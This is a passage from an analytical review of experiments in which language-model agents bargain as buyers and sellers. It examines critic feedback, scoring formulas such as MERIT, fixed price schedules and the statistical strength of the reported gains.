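Recent models show no such gap between the roles, at least without advice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold small items for people. According to Practical Ecommerce, the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase, in a market where the median price was about $12, so a better model helped buyers about as much as sellers. On identical items, Opus sellers earned $3.64 more than sellers using the weaker Haiku. These are differences between models, not gains from a critic, so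 they don't show whether advice now helps both roles equally. In a later bargaining game over a laptop, the role pattern was the opposite of that in the balloon game.

### Which models kept improving

For the longer test, four models played 200 runs of five rounds in each role. Fu and colleagues plotted the average price after each round, and their account of the curves comes to this:

| Model | As seller | As buyer |
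|---|---|---|
| Claude-instant | Improved once, then stopped | Did not improve |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Improved over several rounds | Kept improving |
| Claude-v1.3 | Improved over several rounds | Stopped after about three rounds |
| GPT-4 | Improved over several rounds | Kept improving, and paid least |

The deal rate fell in the same runs, so the later averages cover fewer buyers and sellers, and perhaps the more compliant ones.

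Claude-instant improved as a seller after one round of advice, then stopped improving. Its first gain was about as good as any other model's, and in the table it was larger than GPT-3.5-turbo's, so anyone using a one-round test to choose a model for a longer run would have chosen the wrong one. It is unclear why Claude-instant stopped. Its critic may have been too weak to keep giving useful advice, or it may have copied the earlier games accumulating in its prompt. The rising target price probably also made further gains harder.

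Fu and colleagues are inconsistent about which models keep improving through five rounds. They write in the introduction that GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude-v1.3 and GPT-4 can all improve continuously over multiple rounds. When they describe the game, they write that only GPT-4 improves over five rounds and that the other models may level off at about three. In the results, they report that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 keep improving as buyers.

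Part of this is loose wording, because three rounds are already "multiple". But the claims about GPT-3.5-turbo contradict each other unless the earlier one was meant only for sellers, since the model can't both level off at three rounds and keep improving to five. Only GPT-4 appears in every version of the claim. A careful reading is that GPT-4 improves to the fifth round, Claude-instant improves for one round at most, and the other two fall somewhere in between.

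The data may not support anything finer. With 200 runs and the same assumed spread of $2, the averages of two rounds could differ by nearly 40 cents by chance alone. If only 60% of rounds end in a deal, that margin grows to about 50 cents. It would be hard to tell a curve that levels off after three rounds from one that rises by 20 cents a round.

A buyer can also keep improving for more rounds and still save less overall. One that saves another 10 cents each round is 40 cents better off by the fifth round, a third of what a buyer gains by saving $1.20 at once and then stopping. GPT-3.5-turbo kept improving for more rounds than Claude-v1.3 as a buyer, but it gained less than half as much from the first advice. Reports of such runs should give the prices in the first and last rounds along with the shape of the curve.

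The sample command in Fu's code repository runs one of the less impressive cases, a Claude-instant seller with a Claude-instant critic. Anyone who still has access to that model and runs the command should expect the price to rise once and then stay flat. The repository also has a folder of experiments and notebooks for plotting them, which are the obvious place to look for prices by round and for the labels missing from the role results.

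### Longer replies, but not always better prices

Fu and colleagues also counted the characters in each reply. Claude-v1.3 and GPT-4 wrote more after every round of advice. In the examples, the sellers answer the same opening question, whether they would consider $10. Their answers grow from a short refusal into a polished sales pitch.

Claude-v1.3 wrote longer replies than GPT-4 but got a less favourable price and a lower deal rate. Fu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's extra words were more strategic, and they call this strong evidence that the advice makes replies more carefully worded and more effective.

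The comparison shows that reply length is a poor sign of skill. Claude-v1.3's replies kept getting longer after its prices as a buyer had levelled off, so someone reading only the transcripts might have thought it was still learning. The comparison is far too limited to show that GPT-4's wording got it the better price, because it covers only two models, and they differ in much more than reply length. GPT-4 may simply have made better offers, with fewer words around them.

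The roles don't match either. The sample replies come from sellers, but Fu and colleagues cite the buyers' results for the prices. They also describe GPT-4's deal price first as "higher" and later as "better", though a higher price is worse for a buyer. So it isn't clear that the long replies and the disappointing prices come from the same negotiations.

A direct test would use the same model and advice in every game but limit the length of the model's replies in half of them. If the seller still gets $17 with short replies, the extra sentences weren't raising the price. Those sentences also lengthen a prompt that already grows with every round.

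## Whether the gains hold with other goods, rivals and newer models

Fu and colleagues tested their critic on one cheap item, with scripted opening offers and a rival that kept no memory of earlier rounds. A critic that does well under those conditions could still be of little use to someone buying a car, or selling to a customer who remembers last week's price. Later researchers changed the item, the rival and the models, usually several at once, so their results show fairly well whether a gain survives such changes but not why it does or doesn't.

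### A buyer of a used car

The closest repeat of the original method is a side experiment in *ACE*, the system that coaches people. Language models played both sides of the Honda sale in 200 negotiations, with a buyer who could pay up to $13,500 and a seller who could accept $12,500 or more. In half of them, neither side got advice. In the other half, the buyer's prompt contained an earlier negotiation and three suggestions from a critic, as in the balloon game.

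| | Average price | Standard deviation | Buyer's average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | $12,984 | $554 | $516 |
| Advice to the buyer | $12,788 | $749 | $712 |

The price fell by $196, about a fifth of the $1,000 between the two limits. If every negotiation ended in a sale, the standard error of that difference is

√(554²/100 + 749²/100) ≈ $93

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about $12 to $380. The advised buyers probably did do better, but the true gain could be negligible or nearly twice the measured one.

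The designers give no deal rate, but nearly all of the 200 negotiations seem to have ended in a sale, unless the designers filled in a price for the ones that failed. They report a p-value of .038. With 100 prices in each group, these averages and spreads give a p-value of about .037. If 20 of the advised buyers had not bought the Honda, it would have been about .053.

The spread of prices is more worrying. If every price were between $12,500 and $13,500, the standard deviation couldn't be much above $500, and it would be that high only if half the prices were at each end. Both groups have larger standard deviations, so in each group some sellers went below $12,500 or some buyers went above $13,500. The advised group's wider spread suggests that its prices went further outside that range.

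This matters because a few broken limits could account for the whole gain. Suppose eight sellers gave in and sold the car for $10,500, while the other 92 sales averaged $12,987 with a standard deviation of about $340. The overall average would be $12,788 and the standard deviation $749, exactly as reported, yet 92 of the 100 advised buyers would have paid as much as buyers without advice. Many other patterns fit the same average and standard deviation, and only the list of prices could show which one occurred. Sellers giving in this way is plausible, because the same designers found GPT-4 too soft as a seller for people to practise against, and had to start it with a false, higher limit that they lowered as the talks went on.

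It is also unclear how much the three suggestions contributed, since the advised buyers had an earlier negotiation to read as well. (People who got the same kind of advice did not improve measurably.)

### A laptop, with one side or both coached

Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues (2025), in *NegotiationGym*, had GPT-4o haggle with itself over a laptop. After each round, a critic read the transcript and the player's score and added one sentence of strategy to the player's prompt. The researchers ran 20 rounds each with no critic, a critic for the buyer only, a critic for the seller only, and critics for both.

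The figures change every round. The asking price, a, is between $900 and $1,400. The seller's reservation price, f, is $100 to $300 below that. The buyer's reservation price, b, lies at random between the two, at least $50 from each. For a deal at price p, Mangla and colleagues calculate a utility and a share of the surplus for each side:

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | (b − p)/b | (p − f)/(a − f) |
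| Surplus share | (a − p)/(a − f) | (p − f)/(a − f) |

The surplus shares measure the distance from the seller's limit to the asking price, but the buyer can never pay the asking price. Take a laptop with an asking price of $1,150, a seller who will accept $950 and a buyer who will pay $1,050:

| Price | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $950 | 0.095 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
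| $1,000 | 0.048 | 0.25 | 75% | 25% |
| $1,050 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

At $1,050 the seller gets the most the buyer can pay, but the formula credits it with only half the surplus. The other half is credited to the buyer, who gains nothing at that price. Since b lies halfway between f and a on average, a seller whose buyers keep to their budgets can average at most 50% of the measured surplus, and can take at most 83% in any single round. An even split of the real zone of agreement gives the seller about 25%. The seller's share with a critic can still be compared with its share without one, because the ceiling applies in both cases, but comparing the seller's share with the buyer's is not meaningful.

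Mangla and colleagues found that buyers gained more from a critic than sellers did when each round had 20 turns. Coaching only the buyer produced the highest buyer utility and the lowest seller utility of the four arrangements. Coaching only the seller did the reverse, but the seller's utility was only marginally better than with no critic. In the balloon game, sellers had usually gained more.

The utility formulas can't explain the buyers' lead, because they put the buyer at a disadvantage. In the example above, a price change of $10 moves the seller's utility by 0.05 and the buyer's by less than 0.01. But the formulas may have affected the critic's advice. The critic is given the utility as a number, and a buyer that gets the laptop for $950, the best possible price, scores only 0.095. A critic might well treat that score as poor and advise the buyer to bargain harder, whereas a seller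 with an even split scores 0.25.

Mangla and colleagues suggest instead that buyers have more freedom to try different counteroffers, while the seller's floor gives it less. But the buyer has a limit too, and on average the two limits are equally far from the middle of the zone. The asking price seems a better explanation. It is always at least $50 more than the buyer can pay, and $100 more on average. The seller has to come down before any deal is possible, so advice to hold firm near the asking price can't work, however well the seller follows it.

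With 20 turns, every round ended in a deal, but with 10 (five messages from each side), all four arrangements lost some deals. Coaching only the seller shifted the surplus towards the seller but lost the most deals, and coaching both sides lost the fewest. Mangla and colleagues describe the faster deals as an emergent by-product of learning, because the players didn't know about the turn limit. But their critic's prompt for failed rounds includes the instruction to "focus on how to reach a good deal faster next time". With two critics, both sides got that instruction after each failure, so they may have reached deals faster because of it.

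These differences also come from very few rounds. If one arrangement lost two of 20 deals and another lost eight, the gap would still fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The laptop results are a good reason to test a critic under a tight turn limit, but they are not strong evidence about which side benefits more.

### Playing against a rival that remembers

In both tests, a rival learned from earlier rounds only if it had its own critic. In the Google study *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let both sides keep their histories. The seller's cost is $43 and the buyer's budget is $63, so the surplus is $20. Each round lasts at most 10 turns.

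The first experiment tested whether a model would improve from experience alone. Two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash played 20 rounds against each other in each of 49 pairings of seven personas, such as "cunning", "desperate" and "fully rational". The prompts listed the earlier prices and rewards and included instructions to reflect on them and improve. In most pairings, a player's average reward over the last five rounds was about the same as over the first five.

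A newer model's results mostly stagnated, even though it had a record of its past rounds and was told to learn from them. This makes memory alone a less likely explanation for the gains in the balloon game, although the model, the rival and the prompts all differ. The players may still have learned something, since both sides could have improved equally fast.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no single strategy is best against every opponent. Whatever its strategy, a seller with 1,000 possible opening messages must send at least one of them with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or less. A buyer could treat that message as a password, accepting any price up to $63 if it hears it and leaving otherwise. A seller that knew the password would earn the full $20, but the original strategy would earn at most $20/1,000, or 2 cents, on average. Every strategy has a least likely message, so there is a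 buyer like this for any strategy.

Real buyers don't behave that way, but they cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose one buyer will pay up to $63 and another leaves as soon as it hears a price above $53. A seller that insists on $63 earns $20 from the first and nothing from the second, while one that asks for $53 earns $10 from each. The seller can't know which buyer it has until it names a price. The seven personas gave a similar result, since none was consistently the best choice against the others.

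The proof covers a single round against an unknown opponent. Over repeated rounds with the same opponent, a player can learn whom it is dealing with, which is an argument for feedback. But a tactic that worked on one opponent may fail on the next, so a critic's tips need testing on more opponents than the one that inspired them.

### Simulating the opponent

Liu and colleagues' own method works on the player's choice of message instead of its instructions. Before each message, it does the following:

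1. The player thinks of five strategies and writes a message for each.
2. Another model reads the earlier rounds, summarises how the rival tends to behave, and takes the rival's part.
3. For each of the five messages, the player and this stand-in play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The player sends the message that led to the highest reward in the simulation.

This method adapts fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which each player chooses the best reply to its opponent's average past behaviour. It depends on a good stand-in, but if the stand-in's probabilities are off by at most 2 percentage points at each of its five turns, the predicted reward is off by at most 10% of the maximum. In the experiments, the stand-in got better at picking the right message as the history grew.

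The method also raised Gemini's average reward, as both buyer and seller, against Claude, Qwen and Llama models. But it takes a great deal of computation. With four candidate messages per turn, Gemini used about 11 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as it did without the method. With ten candidates, it used about 29 times as many and did hardly any better than with four.

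Liu and colleagues then tested the method against a rival whose critic used Fu and colleagues' original prompt. The player that simulated its opponent consistently did better than this rival, and it also beat rivals that used two other kinds of reflection.

This contest shows which of the two methods is stronger, but it can't show that the critic is useless. In a hypothetical case where the critic raised the rival's earnings from $5 to $8 a round, a 60% gain, the rival would still lose to an opponent that took the other $12. Measuring the critic's effect would require testing the same rival with and without the critic against the same simulating player.

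The two methods also used very different amounts of computation. A critic writes three sentences per round, while the simulating player works through several imagined negotiations before every message. The methods could be combined, since Liu and colleagues treat improving the prompt and selecting among the outputs as separate. A player could follow a critic's advice when writing its five candidate messages and then simulate each one. The contest didn't measure how much each method gains for the same number of tokens, which would be more useful to someone with a limited budget.

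### Practising against one rival and meeting another

The proof that no strategy is always best leaves open whether lessons from practice hold against new opponents. *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. GPT-4o-mini practised five text games, two of them negotiations, against a copy of itself, then faced three models it had not practised against, from the Grok, Gemini and Qwen families.

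During practice, eight versions of the player's prompt competed over five generations. After each generation, the model reviewed a sample of finished games, wrote down lessons and compared them with those in a shared memory. It added new lessons, merged similar ones and deleted any two that contradicted each other. The prompts with the best results survived, and replacements for the rest drew on the lessons.

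At least some of what GPT-4o-mini learned by playing against itself carried over to other opponents. Against the three unfamiliar opponents, its win rate in the simpler negotiation game rose from 31.3% with its original prompt to 54.9% with the final one. In the other negotiation game, it rose from 32.2% to 52.4%. Three existing methods for improving prompts automatically reached only 36.8% to 42.0% in the simpler game.

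MEMO's practice ran to 2,000 games, compared with a handful of rounds in the balloon game. As a safeguard, MEMO kept only prompts that won games, whereas the player in Fu and colleagues' loop receives every suggestion the critic makes, good or bad. Xie and colleagues' win rates can't be converted into a gain in price, because a seller wins whether it gets 51% of the surplus or 90%.

### Lessons from trade talks

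In the games so far, a deal's value is known as soon as the two sides agree. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) makes the players wait to learn this value. Six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's markets once a year for five years. A program checks whether each agreement is feasible, calculates how much trade actually takes place, and gives every country a score out of 100 based on growth, inflation, unemployment, its trade balance and its trade targets.

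Kong and colleagues' agent, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, reviews each agreement after seeing its effects. It writes a short lesson for future talks, and fixed rules update its record of how reliable each partner has been. The researchers had it play 20 games in a row against an unchanging rival and compared it with a version that kept no memory between games.

| | Average score, games 1–3 | Average score, games 18–20 | Rise |
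|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets between games | 58.4 | 65.2 | 6.8 |
| Keeps its memory and lessons | 58.2 | 73.2 | 15.0 |

Only about 8 of the 15 points can be credited to what the agent carried over from earlier games. A version that remembered nothing faced the same rival with the same instructions every time, so it could not learn, yet its score rose by nearly 7 points. The later games may have been easier, or chance may have played a part, since each average covers just nine games. The balloon experiment did not include a version without memory, so the price changes over its five rounds may not all come from learning either.

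Even the 8 points can't be credited to the written lessons alone, because the agent also kept its records of past deals and partners. A separate test within single games gives better evidence that written reflection itself helped. Adding it to an agent that already had memory, planning and partner profiles raised the agent's score from 63.9 to 68.8.

One logged case shows a useful lesson. A manufacturing country asked a neighbour for a larger share of its vehicle market. The neighbour refused, and the country ended the year with almost the same gap in its vehicle exports. At the next year's talks, it asked instead for a smaller concession on machinery, paired with a modest tariff cut. The neighbour signed, and the gap in machinery exports fell from 22% of the target to 9%. The agent had learned to change what it asked for, whereas the balloon critics mostly taught sellers to word the same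 request better.

Kong and colleagues warn that they designed the agent and the game together, and that delayed results favour an agent with a memory. They say the agent's advantage may not carry over to simpler bargaining where the payoff is immediate, as it is in bargaining over a balloon or a car.

### A critic for GPT-5

The models in the tests above are mostly old or small. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger pair, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the player and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic. The critic read batches of practice rounds and rewrote the strategy section of GPT-5's prompt. It saw only what the player could see, plus the score, so it could not leak the rival's hidden limit. An optimisation program called GEPA ran this loop and used the scores to choose among the rewritten prompts.

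The final prompt was then tested on 1,800 new rounds. A third of these had no workable price, and the player scored 1 for walking away. In the rest, it scored the share of the surplus it obtained, or zero if there was no deal. The average score rose from 0.674 to 0.776.

These averages overstate how well the player bargained because they include points for walking away. If GPT-5 refused nearly all of the impossible deals with both prompts, its average share in the rounds where a deal was possible rose from about 51% to about 66%. With the original prompt, it agreed in about 66% of all rounds, which is nearly every round with a workable price. The new prompt lowered that by about 7 percentage points. GPT-5 therefore lost roughly one possible deal in ten, but took about three quarters of the surplus in the others instead of about half. Its expected surplus still rose, not just the price it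 got in the deals it closed.

This is the clearest evidence that written feedback from a critic can still help a much stronger player than those of 2023. But the rival was a program that followed fixed formulas and had six bargaining styles. All six appeared in both the practice and the test rounds, so GPT-5 faced new prices in the test but no new kinds of opponent. The rival's messages were also switched off during practice, so the critic worked from offers rather than conversation. The new prompt closed only 38% of the gap between GPT-5's original score and the score of a solver with full information.

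Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps explain why weak models may get little from good advice. They told each player the rival's exact reservation price, which is better than any tip a critic could give. GPT-5's share of the surplus rose from 56% to 97%. GPT-4o-mini could repeat the price back almost perfectly but didn't ask for it, and its share went from 20% to 18%.

That seems hard to reconcile with GPT-4o-mini's progress in MEMO. The two studies used different games and scoring, and they also used the information differently. Zhang and colleagues put a fact in the prompt and left the model to work out how to use it, while Xie and colleagues tried many prompts and kept those that improved the model's play. A weak player may need advice that has already been tested on it.

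### Models of late 2026

Since GPT-5's release in 2025, some work has turned from written advice to training. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train sellers against a buyer whose weights stay fixed. Its results therefore can't show what a critic would add.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) tests two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, in bargaining over a single item without a critic. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off than no deal, even though it had been given its own cost or value. At least one newer model therefore makes the same mistake as GPT-4.1.

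## What the feedback should contain

The balloon critics mostly gave tips such as "create a sense of urgency". A seller who follows that tip may still not know whether $16 is a good offer halfway through a negotiation. A critic could be more exact by giving the player a formula for scoring any price, or by comparing the player's finished negotiation with a list of known mistakes. Researchers have tried the formula with language models and the list with people.

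### A score that the buyer calculates

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, put a formula in the prompt of a language-model buyer and told it to aim for the highest score. A follow-up by Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, added newer models and gave the score its current name, MERIT. It combines three quantities:

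- **Consumer surplus** is (limit − price)/(limit − cost), the buyer's share of the total surplus.
- **Negotiation power** is (first ask − price)/(first ask − cost), which measures how far the buyer has moved the seller from its first ask towards its cost.
- **Acquisition ratio** measures how similar the item bought is to the item wanted, judging by the text that describes them. A buyer who wanted a DSLR camera and got an ordinary digital one scores 0.78. With only one item for sale, the ratio is always 1.

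MERIT = 1.0139 × consumer surplus + 0.8812 × negotiation power + 1.1049 × acquisition ratio

The highest possible score is 3. Oh and colleagues found the weights by showing people pairs of negotiations, asking which was better for the buyer, and fitting the formula to their answers. MERIT scored 0.80 at predicting those answers, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

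In one of their examples, a camera buyer has a limit of $500, the seller's first ask was $550, and the buyer is considering a deal at $450. The buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, so it has to guess:

| Guess at the seller's cost | Consumer surplus | Negotiation power | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 100/150 = 0.67 | 2.20 |
| $350 | 50/150 = 0.33 | 100/200 = 0.50 | 1.88 |

The same $450 looks worse if the seller has more room to come down. The buyer's instructions are to assume the lowest realistic cost for the seller, which gives it a reason to keep bargaining. It then revises this guess as the seller responds. One buyer first guessed $300, then raised its guess to $350 after the seller came down by only $50.

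In MERIT, unlike in the balloon loop, the player estimates its own score during the negotiation, no separate critic reads the transcript afterwards, and nothing carries over to another round. A gain from MERIT is therefore not evidence either way about whether a player can learn between rounds.

### What the score rewards

Suppose the camera seller's cost really is $400. Here are the scores for several outcomes, using the formula in the buyer's prompt:

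| Outcome | Buyer's surplus | MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at $425 | $75 | 2.60 |
| Deal at $450 | $50 | 2.20 |
| Deal at $500 | $0 | 1.40 |
| Deal at $520 | −$20 | 1.08 |
| No deal | $0 | 0 |

A deal at $500 leaves the buyer no better off than no deal, but its MERIT score is 1.40 points higher. Most of that difference comes from the acquisition ratio, which adds 1.10 points for getting the camera at any price. MERIT therefore favours a safe deal over holding out for a lower price. Suppose a buyer can always close at $450, but could hold out for $425 and risk losing some deals. Holding out raises its expected surplus if it still closes at least 67% of its deals, but it has to close at least 85% to raise its MERIT score.

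It's doubtful that people value a deal this highly, because each pair in the survey compared two purchases. The acquisition weight reflects how much people preferred the right camera to a similar one, rather than to no camera. The researchers themselves assumed that a failed negotiation should score zero.

The $520 row is worse, because a buyer trying only to maximize its score would overpay by $20 rather than leave without a deal. Oh and colleagues also instruct the buyer never to exceed its limit, but models don't always follow such instructions. Anyone reusing the formula should give every deal beyond the limit a negative score.

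### Results on AgoraBench

Oh and colleagues tested MERIT on AgoraBench, their own set of nine simulated markets, five with one product for sale and four with several. In most markets, either side may mislead the other, and some markets add a complication such as a monopoly, payment by instalments or a seller with a bad reputation. Each buyer negotiates ten times for each of nine kinds of product in every market, and a failed negotiation scores zero. The comparison buyers did not have the formula and used ReAct, a standard prompt that has the model reason before it acts.

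Two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, bargained as buyers against a DeepSeek-v3.2 seller. With MERIT in the prompt, their average score rose from 1.32 to 1.40 for single products and from 1.13 to 1.42 for several products. Five older GPT and Gemini buyers faced a Gemini-1.5-pro seller, and their average rose from 1.16 to 1.58 for single products and from 1.36 to 1.58 for several.

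For some buyers, the gain came mostly from closing more deals. In the markets with several products, gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 0.986 to 1.410 and its deal rate from 65.3% to 86.6%. Dividing the score by the deal rate gives about 1.51 points per completed deal before and 1.63 after, so roughly three quarters of the gain came from closing more deals. The pattern was more extreme for Gemini-1.5-flash, one of the older buyers, whose deal rate for single products rose from 63.2% to 99.8% while its score per completed deal fell slightly.

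The formula may not have caused those extra deals, because the buyer's prompt also includes an instruction to keep the negotiation active and avoid a failed deal. Adding a similar sentence to the balloon critic's prompt would be an easy experiment.

The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. For Gemini-1.5-pro buying single products, the score rises from 1.708 to 1.760 in the 2025 paper and from 1.354 to 1.841 in the main comparison of the 2026 paper. Most of the difference between the two gains comes from the buyer's score without MERIT, which should have been about the same in both papers.

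### Do the buyers save money?

Oh and colleagues put the score in the buyer's prompt and then used it to grade the buyer. The formula rewards closing a deal at any price, so a buyer could score better just by doing that. To answer this objection, they also reported plain prices and profits in the single-product markets for three other buyers: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Profit per attempt is the same as expected surplus. The comparison includes OG-Narrator, a method in which a fixed schedule sets the buyer's offers and the model only puts them into words.

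| Buyer | Method | MERIT | Deal rate | Average price in deals | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | ReAct | 1.849 | 99.6% | $278.60 | $22.50 |
| | MERIT prompt | 2.027 | 99.1% | $270.10 | $30.70 |
| | OG-Narrator | 1.423 | 50.4% | $184.70 | $25.10 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | ReAct | 1.675 | 100% | $286.70 | $14.40 |
| | MERIT prompt | 1.874 | 99.8% | $276.90 | $24.10 |
| | OG-Narrator | 0.333 | 12.2% | $176.30 | $6.30 |
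| Sonnet 4.5 | ReAct | 1.457 | 99.8% | $295.00 | $6.10 |
| | MERIT prompt | 1.778 | 99.8% | $281.50 | $19.60 |
| | OG-Narrator | 1.856 | 67.1% | $218.00 | $40.60 |

The comparison with ReAct is convincing. All three buyers already closed nearly every deal with ReAct, so they had little to gain by closing more, but they paid 3% to 5% less with MERIT. The discount was small, but they had been paying close to their limits, so GPT-5.1's profit rose by about a third and Sonnet 4.5's more than tripled.

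With MERIT, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 still left most of the money to the seller. The 2025 paper lists the limits and costs of all nine products. The limits average $301, which fits the profits in the table, and the average gap between limit and cost is about $77. GPT-5.1 took 40% of that gap and Sonnet 4.5 took 26%.

MERIT compares much less favourably with OG-Narrator. Sonnet 4.5 earned twice as much with OG-Narrator's fixed schedule as with MERIT, despite losing a third of its deals, and even had a higher MERIT score. For GPT-5.1, the fixed schedule earned slightly more than ReAct but scored far lower, because the MERIT score penalises lost deals so heavily. Oh and colleagues consider these figures consistent with their main findings. They are consistent with the gains over ReAct, but not with the claim that MERIT beats both alternatives.

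OG-Narrator's low average prices can also mislead. GPT-5.1 seems to have paid $94 less per item with the schedule than with ReAct. But its profit per completed deal was only about $50, so the goods it bought had an average limit of about $235, not $301, because it failed more often to buy the expensive ones. When a test includes several goods, a falling average price can simply mean that the buyer is completing fewer deals on expensive goods such as smartphones.

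### A fixed price schedule

OG-Narrator comes from *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, which found that buyers left to themselves opened far too high. Depending on the model, their first bids averaged 81% to 100% of their budgets. The schedule starts at half the budget, B, and rises in equal steps to the whole of it:

offer = (0.5 + 0.5 × t/T) × B

Here t is the current turn and T is the maximum number of turns. The buyer accepts as soon as the seller's price is at or below the scheduled offer. For a camera buyer with $500 and ten turns, the offers start at $250 and rise by $25 a turn.

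The ChatGPT seller that the schedule beat in 2024 was easy to exploit. The buyers took well over 100% of the available profit, so the seller lost money overall. A seller that refuses to sell below cost is a harder test. The camera cost its seller $400, and the schedule doesn't reach that price until t = 6, so the seller would lose money by accepting any earlier offer. Oh and colleagues report that patient sellers such as Gemini-1.5-pro kept negotiating without reaching a deal, while DeepSeek-v3.2 tended to leave early. In the single-product markets, gpt-oss-20b closed 5.6% of its deals this way.

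The three newer buyers used the same schedule, but their deal rates were 12% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 67% for Sonnet 4.5. With 450 attempts per buyer, these differences are far too large to be chance. A program chose the offers, so the differences probably come from how each model worded them, and they are some of the better evidence that wording matters. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been good at making a low offer without driving the seller away.

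A schedule can also be less rigid than this. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) divides the work the same way for haulage prices but calculates them with a fuller theory of concessions. With a critic in the loop, the program could handle the prices and the critic could advise only on the wording.

### Asking about the seller may be enough

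MERIT changed what buyers wrote in their private reasoning. In ten dialogues with GPT-4o as the buyer, Oh and colleagues found that 21 of 82 sentences with MERIT were about the seller's costs, profits or next move, compared with 1 of 48 with ReAct. The ReAct buyers wrote more about tactics, such as pretending not to be interested.

Perhaps the buyer only needs to be asked to think about the seller, without a formula. To test this, they gave buyers a prompt with no score. Before each move, the buyer had to consider the seller's likely minimum price, how flexible the seller seemed, and how the next offer might affect that flexibility.

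| Buyer | Products | ReAct | MERIT prompt | Questions about the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 1.120 | 1.606 | 1.636 |
| GPT-4o | Several | 1.045 | 1.563 | 1.572 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | One | 1.708 | 1.760 | 1.832 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | Several | 1.638 | 1.768 | 1.774 |

The questions did slightly better than the formula in all four cases, so the formula wasn't necessary. The result also weakens the objection about grading buyers with their own instructions, because buyers that never saw the formula scored just as well on it. The questions weren't entirely independent, though, because a Gemini model wrote them after reading dialogues by buyers that had used MERIT.

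Thinking about the seller may not always be enough. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports that models given the other side's preferences took them into account accurately and early, but didn't reliably get better outcomes. That game involved several issues at once, which makes it harder to turn knowledge into a good offer than when bargaining over a single price. Bergemann and colleagues argue that a model's own strategic reasoning limits how much it can gain from prompting.

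A critic can help by asking about the seller and then spelling out what the answer implies. A weak player will get more use from "The seller came down by $50 and then stopped, so its cost may be near $400, and $450 would split the difference" than from "think about the seller's position".

### Eight mistakes to look for

*ACE*, which coaches people, gives no overall score. It checks for eight kinds of mistake, two in the buyer's preparation and six in the negotiation itself. The list is based partly on negotiations between MBA students. The last column shows how well ACE detected the mistakes in test transcripts, as an F1 score (1 is perfect).

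| What ACE checks | What a buyer should do | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Set it at the stated budget | – |
| Target price | Aim for the lowest third of the range from the market minimum to the limit | – |
| Breaking the ice | Start with a social remark | 0.83 |
| First offer | Name a price before the seller does | 0.93 |
| Opening price | Open low enough to leave room to reach the target | 0.85 |
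| Counteroffers | Concede less than half the remaining distance | 0.73 |
| Reasons | Support each of the first four offers with a reason | 0.67 |
| Closing | Praise the other side or recall one's own concessions, and don't gloat | 0.54 |

The price rules are exact. If the buyer speaks first, its opening offer should be no more than 90% of its target. For the Honda, with a target of $11,700, the limit is $10,530, which is the offer ACE recommended to one student. If the seller has already named a price, the midpoint between that price and the buyer's opening offer should be no higher than the target.

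For each of the next three offers, the rule is:

new offer < (buyer's previous offer + the lower of the seller's ask and the buyer's limit)/2

In a sample transcript, a buyer with a limit of $13,500 opened at $12,500 and broke this rule three times:

| Previous offer | Seller's ask | New offer should be below | Actual offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,500 | $15,000 | $13,000 | $13,100 |
| $13,100 | $14,500 | $13,300 | $13,300 |
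| $13,300 | $14,000 | $13,400 | $13,500 |

The buyer ended up paying its limit, so it gained nothing. The rule identifies each mistake and gives a price that would have avoided it, which is more specific than correct but general advice such as "be firmer". ACE then explains the mistake and rewrites the buyer's message without it.

The opening and counteroffer rules both have weaknesses. A seller can make the opening rule unreasonable by asking for more. In the same transcript, the seller opened at $16,000, so the buyer would have had to open at $7,400 to bring the midpoint down to $11,700, although similar cars sell for at least $11,000. The counteroffer rule is lenient, because a buyer that opens at $12,500 can offer just under $13,000, $13,250 and $13,375 without breaking it. By the third of these offers, it has conceded nearly seven eighths of the distance from its opening offer to its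 limit.

### The trial with 374 people

ACE's designers tested the feedback on 374 people, who played buyers against a GPT-4 seller. Everyone first bargained over the Honda. One group then got ACE's feedback, another got advice in the style of Fu and colleagues, and the rest got no feedback. The second negotiation was over a summer sublet, for which the buyer could pay up to $8,100 and the seller's minimum was $7,500.

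| Feedback | People | Average car price, before feedback | Average sublet price, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 119 | $12,891 | $7,528 |
| Fu-style advice | 129 | $12,889 | $7,751 |
| None | 126 | $12,948 | $7,827 |

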